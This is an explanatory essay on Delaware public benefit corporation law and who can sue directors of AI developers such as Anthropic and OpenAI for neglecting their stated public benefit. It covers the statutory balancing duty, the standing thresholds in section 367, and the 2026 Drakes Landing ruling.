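# Enforcing the mission of AI developers organised as public benefit corporations

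## What is a public benefit corporation, and which AI developers are organised as one?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a benefit to the public, and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside the owners' financial interests. Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies, introduced the form in 2013. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two leading AI developers now organised as PBCs. Both commit in their founding documents to the good of humanity. Whether anyone can enforce those commitments depends mostly on company law, including a few short sections that Delaware added for PBCs.

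### How an ordinary corporation works

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state. Section 102 of the Delaware Code lists what the charter must contain, including the company's name and its business or purpose. The charter binds the company and its directors. Delaware law governs disputes about how a company incorporated there is run, so it governs Anthropic's board even though the company's offices are in San Francisco.

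The owners, whom Delaware law calls stockholders, elect a board of directors. The board manages the company, which in practice means choosing the chief executive and approving the largest decisions. Because directors control other people's money, they have fiduciary duties. They must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and must not put their own interests first (the duty of loyalty).

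When directors break these duties, they often harm the company itself. The board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors seldom choose to sue themselves. The law therefore lets a stockholder bring the company's claim on its behalf in a derivative suit, with any damages going to the company. A casebook on the open platform H2O notes that section 327, which governs these suits, sets no minimum holding, so a single share can be enough in an ordinary corporation.

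Delaware directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and the courts read that narrowly. James McRitchie, a stockholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued Meta's directors for pursuing the company's profits at the expense of the wider economy. McRitchie argued that because most investors hold shares in many companies, directors who serve stockholders must avoid damaging those stockholders' other holdings. The complaint cited Meta's internal research, which found that heavier Instagram use worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, took the allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, and still dismissed the suit. Laster held that directors serve stockholders as investors in that one company. The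 opinion gives the example of a factory that switches to a cheaper, dirtier process. Its owner keeps all of the extra profit, while the surrounding community suffers most of the harm. Fiduciary duty does not prevent this. Laster pointed instead to outside law, such as bans or taxes on the harmful activity, and to founders' freedom to write different duties into the company's charter.

This does not require directors to maximise the next quarter's earnings. Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, a law firm's note on the ruling, records that directors may consider a broad range of issues in seeking long-term value. The board of an ordinary AI company can pay for safety testing on the grounds that a disaster would ruin the company, but it cannot treat the safety of outsiders as a goal in its own right and knowingly make stockholders poorer for it.

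The rule is strictest when directors sell control of the company, because they must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing the bid would have breached their duties, because the bid was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

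### What Delaware changed in 2013

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* took effect on 1 August 2013 and added a subchapter on public benefit corporations (PBCs) to the state's corporation law. A PBC is an ordinary corporation except where that subchapter provides otherwise. It has stockholders, an elected board and fiduciary duties, and it can pay dividends. Its PBC status does not exempt it from tax.

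Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's charter to state in its heading that the company is a PBC, and to name one or more specific public benefits that the company will promote. It defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Its examples range from artistic and religious effects to scientific and technological ones. The definition does not require the benefit to be measurable or of any particular size.

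Section 365(a) requires directors to manage the company in a manner that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Directors of every PBC must consider the people materially affected, whatever the charter says. For an AI developer, those people might include users, workers whose jobs the technology changes and people living near data centres. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), when describing the company's status, mentions only shareholders' financial interests and the benefit to the broader public.

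Suppose a developer has a profitable model ready and its safety team asks for three more months of testing. The delay would be expensive, and the board doubts that the company would ever earn the money back through a better reputation or fewer lawsuits. Directors of an ordinary corporation would struggle to justify waiting, but directors of a PBC whose charter names the safe development of AI can wait, because safety counts for its own sake. They could also release the model on schedule. Section 365(a) does not weight or rank the three interests that directors must balance, so a board that has considered all three and favoured revenue has, on the face of the text, still balanced them.

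Delaware's legislature has not changed the wording of section 365(a) since 2013, but it has relaxed the rules around it. The original Act allowed an existing company to become a PBC only if holders of 90% of each class of its shares agreed, and it gave dissenting stockholders a right to have the court value their shares. The current text contains neither of these special rules, and a company can now convert by amending its charter in the usual way. The original Act also required every PBC to include the designation in its name. The designation is now optional, although Anthropic, PBC and OpenAI Group PBC both use it.

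For thirteen years it was unclear how a court would read the balancing requirement. The Court of Chancery issued its first decision on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026. It confirmed that those duties have a different purpose in a PBC, even in a sale of control, where an ordinary board would have to seek the best value for stockholders. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors Gadinis discusses could have taken their doubts about the buyer into account.

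### Other states, B Corps and the numbers

Other states created such a form before Delaware did, and Delaware's statute is atypical. The general name in the US is "benefit corporation", and many states based their laws on a template called the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, or Model Act. The Model Act commits every benefit corporation to a general benefit to society and the environment, whereas Delaware has each company choose its own specific benefit. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026), an annual survey from New York University's law school, reports that 41 states have a benefit corporation law in one place and 42 in another, plus the District of Columbia. It also lists eight states without one, which fits the higher figure.

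People often confuse benefit corporations with "B Corps". B Lab, a private nonprofit, certifies companies of any legal form as B Corporations if they meet its social and environmental standards. Benefit corporation status comes from state law, and a Delaware company obtains it by filing a charter that contains the required wording. No one inspects the company's conduct first, and it needs no certificate from B Lab or anyone else unless its own charter or bylaws require one.

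Nobody has a reliable count of benefit corporations. Researchers at the Grunin Center found close to 7,000 in the 13 jurisdictions whose public records they could check, including 3,057 in Colorado and 2,170 in New York. Only about 1,000 of the Colorado companies were in good standing in April 2026. The count also misses many companies because it excludes Delaware, which publishes no searchable list but which the researchers expect to have one of the largest numbers of benefit corporations. If Delaware cannot readily list its PBCs, it is also not well placed to supervise them.

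Very few benefit corporations are publicly traded. Ortutay mentions the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. Veeva went public in 2013 as a conventional corporation and converted in 2021. All of these companies were far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Most experience with the form therefore comes from private companies with a handful of investors, and it may be a poor guide to how the form works in one of the world's most valuable companies.

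### The AI developers

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021. Its first charter stated its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who reviewed copies of the charters that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. Anthropic later changed the ending to "for the long-term benefit of humanity", the wording used in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public. The new wording is hardly easier to test than the old. Anthropic has also added a safeguard that the statute does not require, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake and elect some of the directors.

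Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The board now answers to a very large number of public investors, under a duty that Delaware wrote for companies of any size.

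OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn, as Frazier (2025) describes in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, "benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the same mission. It held 26% of the company's equity when the conversion closed, and it appoints all of the directors. The "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles published in 2018, is separate from the company's legal charter. OpenAI may follow Anthropic onto the stock market. It filed confidential paperwork for a share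 sale in June 2026 but had not settled on a date, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

Other large developers are ordinary corporations. Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, which is close to Anthropic's wording, but its parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation, as Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. Alphabet's directors therefore have no duty to balance that mission against shareholders' interests. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", created no such duty either, although it appeared prominently in the company's 2004 prospectus. Meta, the defendant in McRitchie's suit, is also an ordinary corporation. Musk's xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation but later gave up that status.

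Two companies with the same legal form and nearly the same stated purpose can still behave very differently. In early 2026 the US Department of War offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a contract that would have given it wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed after adding a restriction of its own, and argued that a good future depends on close cooperation between AI developers and the government. The Grunin Center concludes that the benefit corporation form did not constrain the companies in this case. That seems right, because under section 365(a) each board could describe its decision as a reasonable balance of the three interests, and the section provides no way to tell which board had the better argument.

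The people with the most at stake cannot bring such an argument to court. The balancing requirement exists partly to protect the public, but under section 365(b) directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an unsafe model may have other claims, for instance over a defective product, but cannot sue the directors for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can bring that suit, and Delaware's PBC statute does not authorise any public official to do so.

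## Who can sue when directors neglect the public benefit?

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets the conditions for suing over the balancing requirement. It is only two sentences long, but nearly every phrase adds a requirement that a plaintiff must meet.

### What section 367 requires

The section applies to "any action to enforce the balancing requirement". The Delaware Code otherwise leaves PBCs under the ordinary rules, so a stockholder with a single share can still sue directors for other wrongs, such as buying company property for themselves at a low price. The two kinds of claim may be hard to separate in practice. If a board released a dangerous model early because one director's other company urgently needed it, a plaintiff could present this as disloyalty, for which one share is enough, or as a failure to balance, which requires the full ownership threshold.

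The section covers every form that a balancing suit could take. It applies to derivative suits and to individual suits, usually called direct suits by lawyers, in which stockholders sue over a wrong done to them personally, such as the loss of a vote. So stockholders cannot avoid the threshold by calling a balancing claim "direct".

The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares, "individually or collectively", so several holders can pool their shares. If the company is listed on a national securities exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million test is easier to meet when a listed company is worth more than $100 million.

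Plaintiffs must hold these shares on the day they file the suit, so recent purchases count. However, the section's last sentence preserves the other conditions for derivative suits, including section 327, which requires a plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. An investor with a few shares could therefore buy more after a bad decision to reach the threshold, but someone who owned none could not buy in just to challenge it.

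Until 2020 the wording was looser. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) provided that holders of the same minimum amounts "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", which gave them a right to sue without expressly denying it to anyone else. A small holder could have argued that the ordinary single-share rule still applied, or that the section did not apply to direct suits.

The Delaware General Assembly closed off both arguments with House Bill 341, which turned the permission into a prohibition on any type of action below the threshold. The bill passed with one vote against it across both chambers, and the governor signed it on 16 July 2020, less than six weeks after its introduction. The change to section 367 took effect immediately. The official synopsis calls the amendment a clarification, which suggests that legislators thought the threshold had always bound everyone. Goodwin's *New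 Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020), a law firm's note, also calls it a clarification. But the new text is plainly stricter than the old, whatever the legislature originally meant.

### Why outsiders have no claim

Under section 365(b), directors owe outsiders no duty, so outsiders have no claim to bring. This excludes them more completely than any ownership threshold could, because a threshold like the one in section 367 only limits who can bring a claim.

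This provision seems to conflict with section 365(a), which requires directors to weigh the interests of those same people. The two are consistent only because directors owe the duty of balancing to the company and its stockholders. Anthropic's board must consider the interests of a translator who loses work to Claude, or a family living beside a data centre, but if it ignores them, the legal wrong is to Anthropic.

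The exclusion does not affect claims under other law. It also depends on the interest at stake rather than the person, so a ChatGPT user who owns enough of OpenAI can sue as a stockholder, although using ChatGPT does not strengthen the claim.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Even if they were right and could prove that the board had given safety no thought, they could not have brought a balancing claim as scientists or as members of the humanity that the charter mentions, though they could buy shares and become stockholders.

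### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Before the listing, very few investors could have reached the 2% threshold. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at its last valuation as a private company, $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A 2% holding was then worth $19.3 billion, so an investor with no existing shares would have had to supply almost 30% of the round.

The listing lowered the requirement to $2 million in stock. At the sale price of $83 a share, a plaintiff needs 24,097 shares, or roughly one 750,000th of the company. Anthropic's notice of the sale (2026) gives that price and an initial size of 980 million shares, about 24 million of them from existing stockholders. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, for a total of 1.127 billion shares worth about $93.5 billion at the sale price.

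| Company | Valuation | Value of 2% | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026, unlisted | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, November 2026, listed | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, November 2026, unlisted | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion |

As the share price rises, stockholders need fewer shares to meet the $2 million threshold for suing. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day, when 17,938 shares would have been enough. By midday the price had fallen to about $107, which raised the number to 18,692. The threshold has been in the statute since 2013 and has not been adjusted for inflation.

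Shareholders can meet the test more easily still by pooling their shares. At the offer price, a hundred of Anthropic's critics could meet it if each bought 241 shares for about $20,000, and a thousand could do so with 25 shares each, for $2,075. They would be wise to buy a few more in case the price fell before they filed. They could challenge only decisions that the board made after they had bought their shares. Because they could later sell the shares, holding $2 million worth is a manageable requirement for a campaign group with wealthy supporters.

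Many single shareholders also qualify. The shares in the public offering alone could be divided into more than 46,000 holdings of the minimum size. Likely candidates include Anthropic's founders, early investors, large investment funds and longer-serving employees who own stock. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the offer price. This stock should count too, because Section 367 sets its threshold by ownership and does not mention votes. Google could therefore, in principle, sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the good of humanity, even though it develops rival models.

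Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly, but the trust almost certainly holds too little stock to sue alone under section 367. Its single Class T share is one of roughly 18 billion, far short of 2%. The share also has no economic rights, so it is hard to see how it could have a market value of $2 million. Because section 367 adds the plaintiffs' holdings together, the trust could perhaps join a suit with an ordinary stockholder who owned enough. It would have little reason to, because it can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, which is faster than suing them.

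OpenAI is still unlisted, so its shareholders need at least 2% of its shares to sue. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round that could grow to $20 billion. An investor who supplied all of it would own about 1.6% of the company and still could not sue. The OpenAI Foundation's stake easily clears the threshold, but the foundation appoints the whole board, so it would be suing over its own choices. Microsoft, which has invested in at least four earlier rounds, very probably qualifies too, and perhaps a few of the other largest backers do, but these companies also do business with OpenAI and would put that relationship at risk by suing. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which at the present valuation would reduce the minimum holding from $25 billion to $2 million.

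The threshold is therefore still a formidable barrier at OpenAI for now, but it is no longer the main one at Anthropic. Smaller listed PBCs provide weak evidence that the threshold isn't the main barrier for them either. Anyone with $2 million of Veeva's stock could have brought a balancing claim since 2021, yet Delaware courts issued no decision on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026. Directors may have given nobody cause to sue, or the shareholders who could sue may not have wanted to.

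### Why a qualifying stockholder might not sue

A stockholder who sues to defend the mission can expect to gain almost nothing from winning, because any damages go to the company. Even an unrealistically large recovery of $1 billion from Anthropic's directors would be worth only about $1,300 to a stockholder with the minimum $2 million holding. The case could cost many times that.

As Goodwin notes, a PBC's charter can rule out money damages for this kind of breach, which leaves injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). This discourages clients and also their lawyers, since those who specialise in stockholder suits typically take their fee from the money they recover. Delaware courts can also award fees when a suit brings a company some other benefit, but the lawyers would first have to win a case in which the directors have a strong advantage.

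Winning might even make the plaintiff poorer. If a stockholder in the earlier example won an order for three more months of testing and the share price fell by 5%, the minimum holding would lose $100,000 in value. Most of the benefit of a safer model would go to people who had no part in the suit or its costs.

Diversified investors have a better financial reason to care. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies could lose much more from an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy than it would gain from Anthropic's early release of a model. McRitchie made a similar argument against Meta and lost, but a PBC's directors have to consider outsiders, so such a fund would have both a motive and a recognised claim. It would also have a strong incentive to let another fund pay for the lawsuit.

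That leaves people who would sue out of conviction, such as a charity with an endowment or a former employee with valuable stock. Such people exist, and one determined plaintiff is enough to start a case. But enforcement is fragile when a duty meant to protect humanity depends on someone rich enough to qualify and willing to act against their own financial interest.

Investors have a much more ordinary reason to sue, which is that they think the board has given the mission too much weight. Section 367 covers this complaint too, because directors must also weigh stockholders' financial interests. If the three months of testing cost Anthropic 5% of its value, a fund with a $1 billion holding would lose $50 million. The fund could not easily vote the directors out. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports the company's warning that its structure may make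 directors difficult for voting shareholders to replace. The fund could sell its shares only at the lower price, so it might well prefer to sue.

A fund suing because the board did too much for the public would face the same threshold as a plaintiff suing because it did too little, and judges would defer to the board equally in both cases. But the fund would be protecting its own money, so a cautious board may worry more about that kind of suit. The first decision on PBC directors' duties concerned a sale of control, when investors have the most money directly at stake.

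Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on benefit corporations, calls these statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". They help managers who already want to pursue a mission but do little about managers who don't. Joo (2026), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, agrees with this description but is more pessimistic about what it implies. Joo thinks the statutes at best make responsible behaviour easier. The essay mainly covers laws based on the Model Act, but the criticism applies at least as well to Delaware, where the law allows a stockholder to defend the mission but provides no incentive to do so.

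### The Model Act's enforcement proceeding

States that follow the Model Act, which B Lab drafted, handle these disputes through a benefit enforcement proceeding. Under the Model Act, this is the only way to bring a claim that a benefit corporation has failed to pursue its public benefit or that someone has broken a duty under the act. Illinois is one of the states that have adopted the procedure.

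The company can start the proceeding, as can holders of 2% of "a class or series" of its shares and holders of 5% of a parent company. Many versions of the act also let a company's charter or bylaws name others who may sue. A developer could name a safety organisation or a committee of its employees. Delaware has no equivalent provision, and section 367 bars any plaintiff below the ownership threshold, so a Delaware charter probably could not give anyone else standing.

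The Model Act's phrase "a class or series" would let Anthropic's trust bring a proceeding by itself, because the trust's single share is the whole of Class T. Delaware counts all outstanding shares together, so the trust's share is a tiny fraction of the total.

For other stockholders in a very large listed company, suing is harder under B Lab's Model Act than under Delaware's law. The Model Act has no $2 million alternative to its 2% threshold, so an investor in Anthropic's ordinary shares would need 2% of them, worth billions of dollars. The investor would also need to have owned that much when the board made the decision. The drafters were probably thinking of small private companies, in which 2% is a modest stake.

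Massachusetts has removed that difficulty by allowing any shareholder, however small the holding, and any director to bring the proceeding. The directors' right to sue deserves more attention than it gets, because directors see the board's papers and hear its discussions. If a majority dismissed a warning about a new model, a dissenting director would know long before any investor. Suing colleagues would be very hard on a director personally, though, and few would do it except in an extreme case.

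The Model Act, B Lab's template, does not strengthen the financial incentive to sue. It provides that a benefit corporation "shall not be liable for monetary damages" for failing to pursue or create a public benefit, and Massachusetts has the same rule. The rule has a sensible reason, since damages would come from the company whose mission the plaintiff wants to protect. But it means the proceeding appeals mainly to people who care about the mission for its own sake, and the Model Act requires those people to own a lot of stock.

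### Should more people be able to sue?

The first argument usually made for narrow standing is that it limits nuisance suits. Companies often settle even hopeless claims because defending them is expensive. A plaintiff could easily allege that directors failed to balance three broad interests in almost any decision. If everyone whom an AI developer materially affects could sue, there would be billions of potential plaintiffs, including competitors and people who object to AI altogether.

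Defenders of narrow standing also worry about accountability. Some users want the most capable model as soon as possible, while other people affected by the developer want it delayed or never built. A board that had to answer to all of them could defend nearly any decision by pointing to whichever group it had helped, so in practice it may not be accountable to anyone. Stockholders at least have an identifiable interest and a vote.

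These are good arguments for limiting who can sue, but they do not justify the limit Delaware chose. An investor with $2 million in shares can bring a nuisance suit as easily as anyone else, and will often have a stronger financial reason to. The accountability argument is also weaker for PBCs, because section 365(a) already requires directors to consider all of these groups. Narrow standing does not make that duty any clearer, and it leaves fewer people able to challenge how directors perform it. Delaware also lets a stockholder with a single share sue over many other breaches of duty, so its law protects a PBC's money better than its mission.

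One way to widen standing without opening it to everyone is to extend it to one chosen group. *To B or not to B* (2017), an article from Vanderbilt on stakeholders' rights in benefit corporations, discusses this "single-stakeholder theory of standing" under the heading "Picking Favorites" and places it among the proposals that fail to protect stakeholders. The obvious difficulty is that the chosen group will sue about its own concerns. Workers, for instance, might challenge redundancies but ignore a privacy problem that affected only customers.

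For AI developers, employees are still the strongest candidates. They can see test results and internal warnings that outsiders never learn about, and they are few enough to identify. A statute could require a minimum number of them, say 100 researchers and engineers, to join a suit. This would filter out personal grievances, as the ownership threshold is supposed to filter out frivolous investors. The weakness of this idea is that many employees at these companies own stock, and some became very rich when Anthropic listed. Anthropic's employee shareholders can already pool their shares and sue, so loyalty, fear for their careers or concern for the value of their shares is more likely to hold them back than the lack of a right to sue.

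Standing for affected people would need tighter limits. A legislature could require a concrete injury and a judge's approval before a claim went ahead, and restrict the remedy to an order that the board reconsider its decision. These limits would deter most nuisance suits, because there would be no money to win. But the injury requirement would also exclude the cases that worry people most about advanced AI, in which a developer takes a small risk of an enormous disaster, because nobody has a concrete injury until the disaster happens.

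Delaware could amend sections 327 and 367 to let employees or affected people bring a derivative suit, which would enforce the duty that directors already owe to the company. Directors would not have to owe a separate duty to every member of the public, so section 365(b) could still deny any duty to outsiders. However, the new plaintiffs would have the same claim as stockholders do now. They would need to prove that directors had failed to balance the three interests, and the safe harbour in section 365(b) protects almost any decision by an informed and disinterested board.

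## What happens in court when a stockholder does sue?

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Nathan Cook, a vice chancellor of the Delaware Court of Chancery, became the first judge to apply this safe harbour (Cook, 2026). The suit was against directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students at American universities. The plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of MPower's common stock, so they met the ownership threshold. Cook dismissed the case before any trial or exchange of evidence, and he did so with prejudice, which means they cannot bring it again.

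### The rescue of MPower

MPower had issued more than $600 million in loans and seemed to be approaching profitability in late 2024. But its agreements with lenders required it to hold $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise money by selling shares. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its directors.

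On 30 January, one day before the deadline, the funds offered $20 million in financing. The offer would also let them convert their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. At such a low price, conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the outline the next day, with Tilden Park's two designees abstaining, and appointed a special committee of three directors with no interest in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. It told the adviser to look for the same amount of money with much less dilution. Other bidders had nine days to submit terms. The adviser turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million themselves. A lawyer for the company recommended putting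 the deal to stockholders, the chief executive agreed, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a stockholder vote. The funds agreed to lend about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new share issues and the hiring or firing of managers.

The plaintiffs sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of not searching hard enough for a better offer, and accused the funds of aiding that breach of duty.

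### Why the directors did not have to seek the best price

The complaint relied on the duty to seek the best price when selling control of a company, which lawyers call *Revlon* after a 1986 ruling about the cosmetics maker. Cook pointed out that Delaware judges use the name for both a standard of conduct, which is what directors are supposed to do, and a standard of review, which is how strictly a judge checks whether they did it.

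Cook held that *Revlon* cannot apply to a PBC as a standard of conduct. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance price against two other interests, so they cannot aim only for the highest price. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the rule would need some modification.

The standard of review is less settled. Delaware judges review directors' decisions at three levels of strictness. Under the business judgment rule, the most lenient, they leave a decision alone unless the directors were disloyal, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent. Enhanced scrutiny, the usual standard for a sale of control, asks whether the directors' aims and methods were reasonable. Entire fairness, the strictest, examines both the process and the price. Cook thought that a sale of control has serious consequences in a PBC too, so judges might still apply what the opinion calls "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask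 whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness.

Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbour, so he did not decide whether this standard applies. According to a footnote, the plaintiffs would almost certainly have failed under the standard anyway. If a later judge adopts it, Delaware courts would look harder at how a PBC's board weighed its mission than they are likely to otherwise, but perhaps only when the company is being sold.

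### How Cook applied the safe harbour

Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook required the plaintiffs to allege facts suggesting that the directors had failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were disinterested, which left two conditions. The statute does not define "informed", so Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning and considered two standards for it. Under the business judgment rule, the plaintiffs would have to show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, and they admitted they had no facts to support that. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would have to show that the directors' efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable. Cook held that they failed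 here too, because they complained only about the search for a better price, which concerns just one of the three interests PBC directors must balance. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the words "public benefit" appear only once in the complaint, to describe MPower's company type.

The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing, since no record showed any. Cook rejected this argument because plaintiffs cannot add to a complaint through a brief, and because they offered no facts to support it. Cook noted that they could have demanded MPower's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law before suing, but chose not to. MPower's directors therefore won without having to show that they had considered students at all. That is an uncomfortable result in a case about a duty to balance, although the plaintiffs had barely raised the issue.

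Cook read the last condition, about sound judgment, as the traditional Delaware test for waste. A plaintiff meets that test only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower received money it urgently needed, which the plaintiffs did not dispute.

The claim that the funds had aided a breach of duty also failed, because section 365(b) treats protected directors as having satisfied their duties, which left no breach to aid. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) notes that this makes the safe harbour broader than others in Delaware's corporation law. If a large investor pressed an AI developer's board to release a model early, the safe harbour would protect the investor from a claim of aiding a breach whenever it protected the directors.

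Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe section 365(b) as in effect "a statutory business judgment rule" (*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). On that view, courts give PBC directors roughly the deference they already give ordinary directors for most decisions, but PBC directors can use it to pursue more than profit.

### What the ruling leaves open

This is one trial judge's decision on one complaint, and the plaintiffs made significant concessions. They accepted that the directors were disinterested and not grossly negligent, and they did not contest the issue of waste. They were also investors who wanted a better price, so nobody in the case argued that MPower had neglected its mission. Morrison Foerster adds that Cook's remarks about *Revlon* do not bind later courts, because the decision did not depend on them.

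Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests", an ambiguous phrase that matters especially for future suits about a mission. Morrison Foerster worries that directors could defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three. A board that released a model to earn revenue would surely have considered the revenue, so on this reading almost no suit about the mission could succeed.

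Cook probably did not mean that. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* had completely ignored two of the interests, so Cook did not have to decide what happens when a complaint covers those two and omits the stockholders' financial interests. The reading also fits badly with section 365(a), since directors cannot make an informed choice between three interests if they know about only one. But defence lawyers can quote the wording until another judge clarifies it.

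### When directors have to pay

Directors who fall outside the safe harbour may still avoid paying damages, because section 102(b)(7) allows a company's charter to include an exculpation clause that frees them from damages for carelessness. Delaware Code's *Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) sets out the exceptions, which include disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law and improper personal benefits. Stockholders who want damages from the directors of an ordinary corporation therefore often try to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

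Section 365(c) makes this much harder in a PBC. Unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation or of section 145, which governs when a company may cover its directors' legal costs and liabilities. Cook suggested that a plaintiff might conceivably plead bad faith by alleging that directors made no attempt to balance at all, but noted that section 365(c) would seem to protect even those directors from damages. The defendants had not relied on the section, so Cook did not rule on it. It remains unclear whether "conflict of interest" refers only to the directors who made the decision or to the whole board.

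Section 365(c) also provides that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore vote on releasing a profitable model and still count as disinterested. Without this rule, boards whose directors are partly paid in stock could easily lose the safe harbour. But while owning stock aligns an ordinary corporation's directors with the stockholders they serve, it draws a PBC's directors towards only one of the three interests they are supposed to weigh.

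### A hypothetical: releasing a model against staff advice

Suppose the developer whose safety team wanted three more months of testing is a listed PBC. The team explains to the board in writing that the model has helped with cyberattacks in tests and that there is no reliable fix. The chief executive warns that a competitor is about to release a similar model, and the board votes to go ahead. A stockholder with just over $2 million in shares wants to sue.

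After *Drakes Landing*, the stockholder should probably start by demanding the company's records under section 220. A stockholder with a holding of any size can do this for a proper purpose, which includes investigating possible wrongdoing if there is a "credible basis" to suspect it. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a low bar. In a 2025 case about Paramount, Vice Chancellor Laster held that news articles citing anonymous sources will generally be reliable enough if the publication is reputable. A report that the board had overruled its own safety researchers might therefore help, though the developer could reply that overruling staff is not wrongdoing.

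A successful demand would produce the board's minutes and the materials directors received for their decision. Emails and other internal records have been much harder to get since Delaware amended section 220 in 2025. The stockholder must now show a "compelling need" for them and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. The company can redact unrelated passages. It can also require that everything it hands over be treated as part of any later complaint, so that a judge can read a damaging page in context.

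If the safety memo was in the board's papers, the stockholder can get it, but it helps the directors show that they were informed. If managers kept the memo from the board, the stockholder has a stronger case but may never see the memo unless an employee leaks it.

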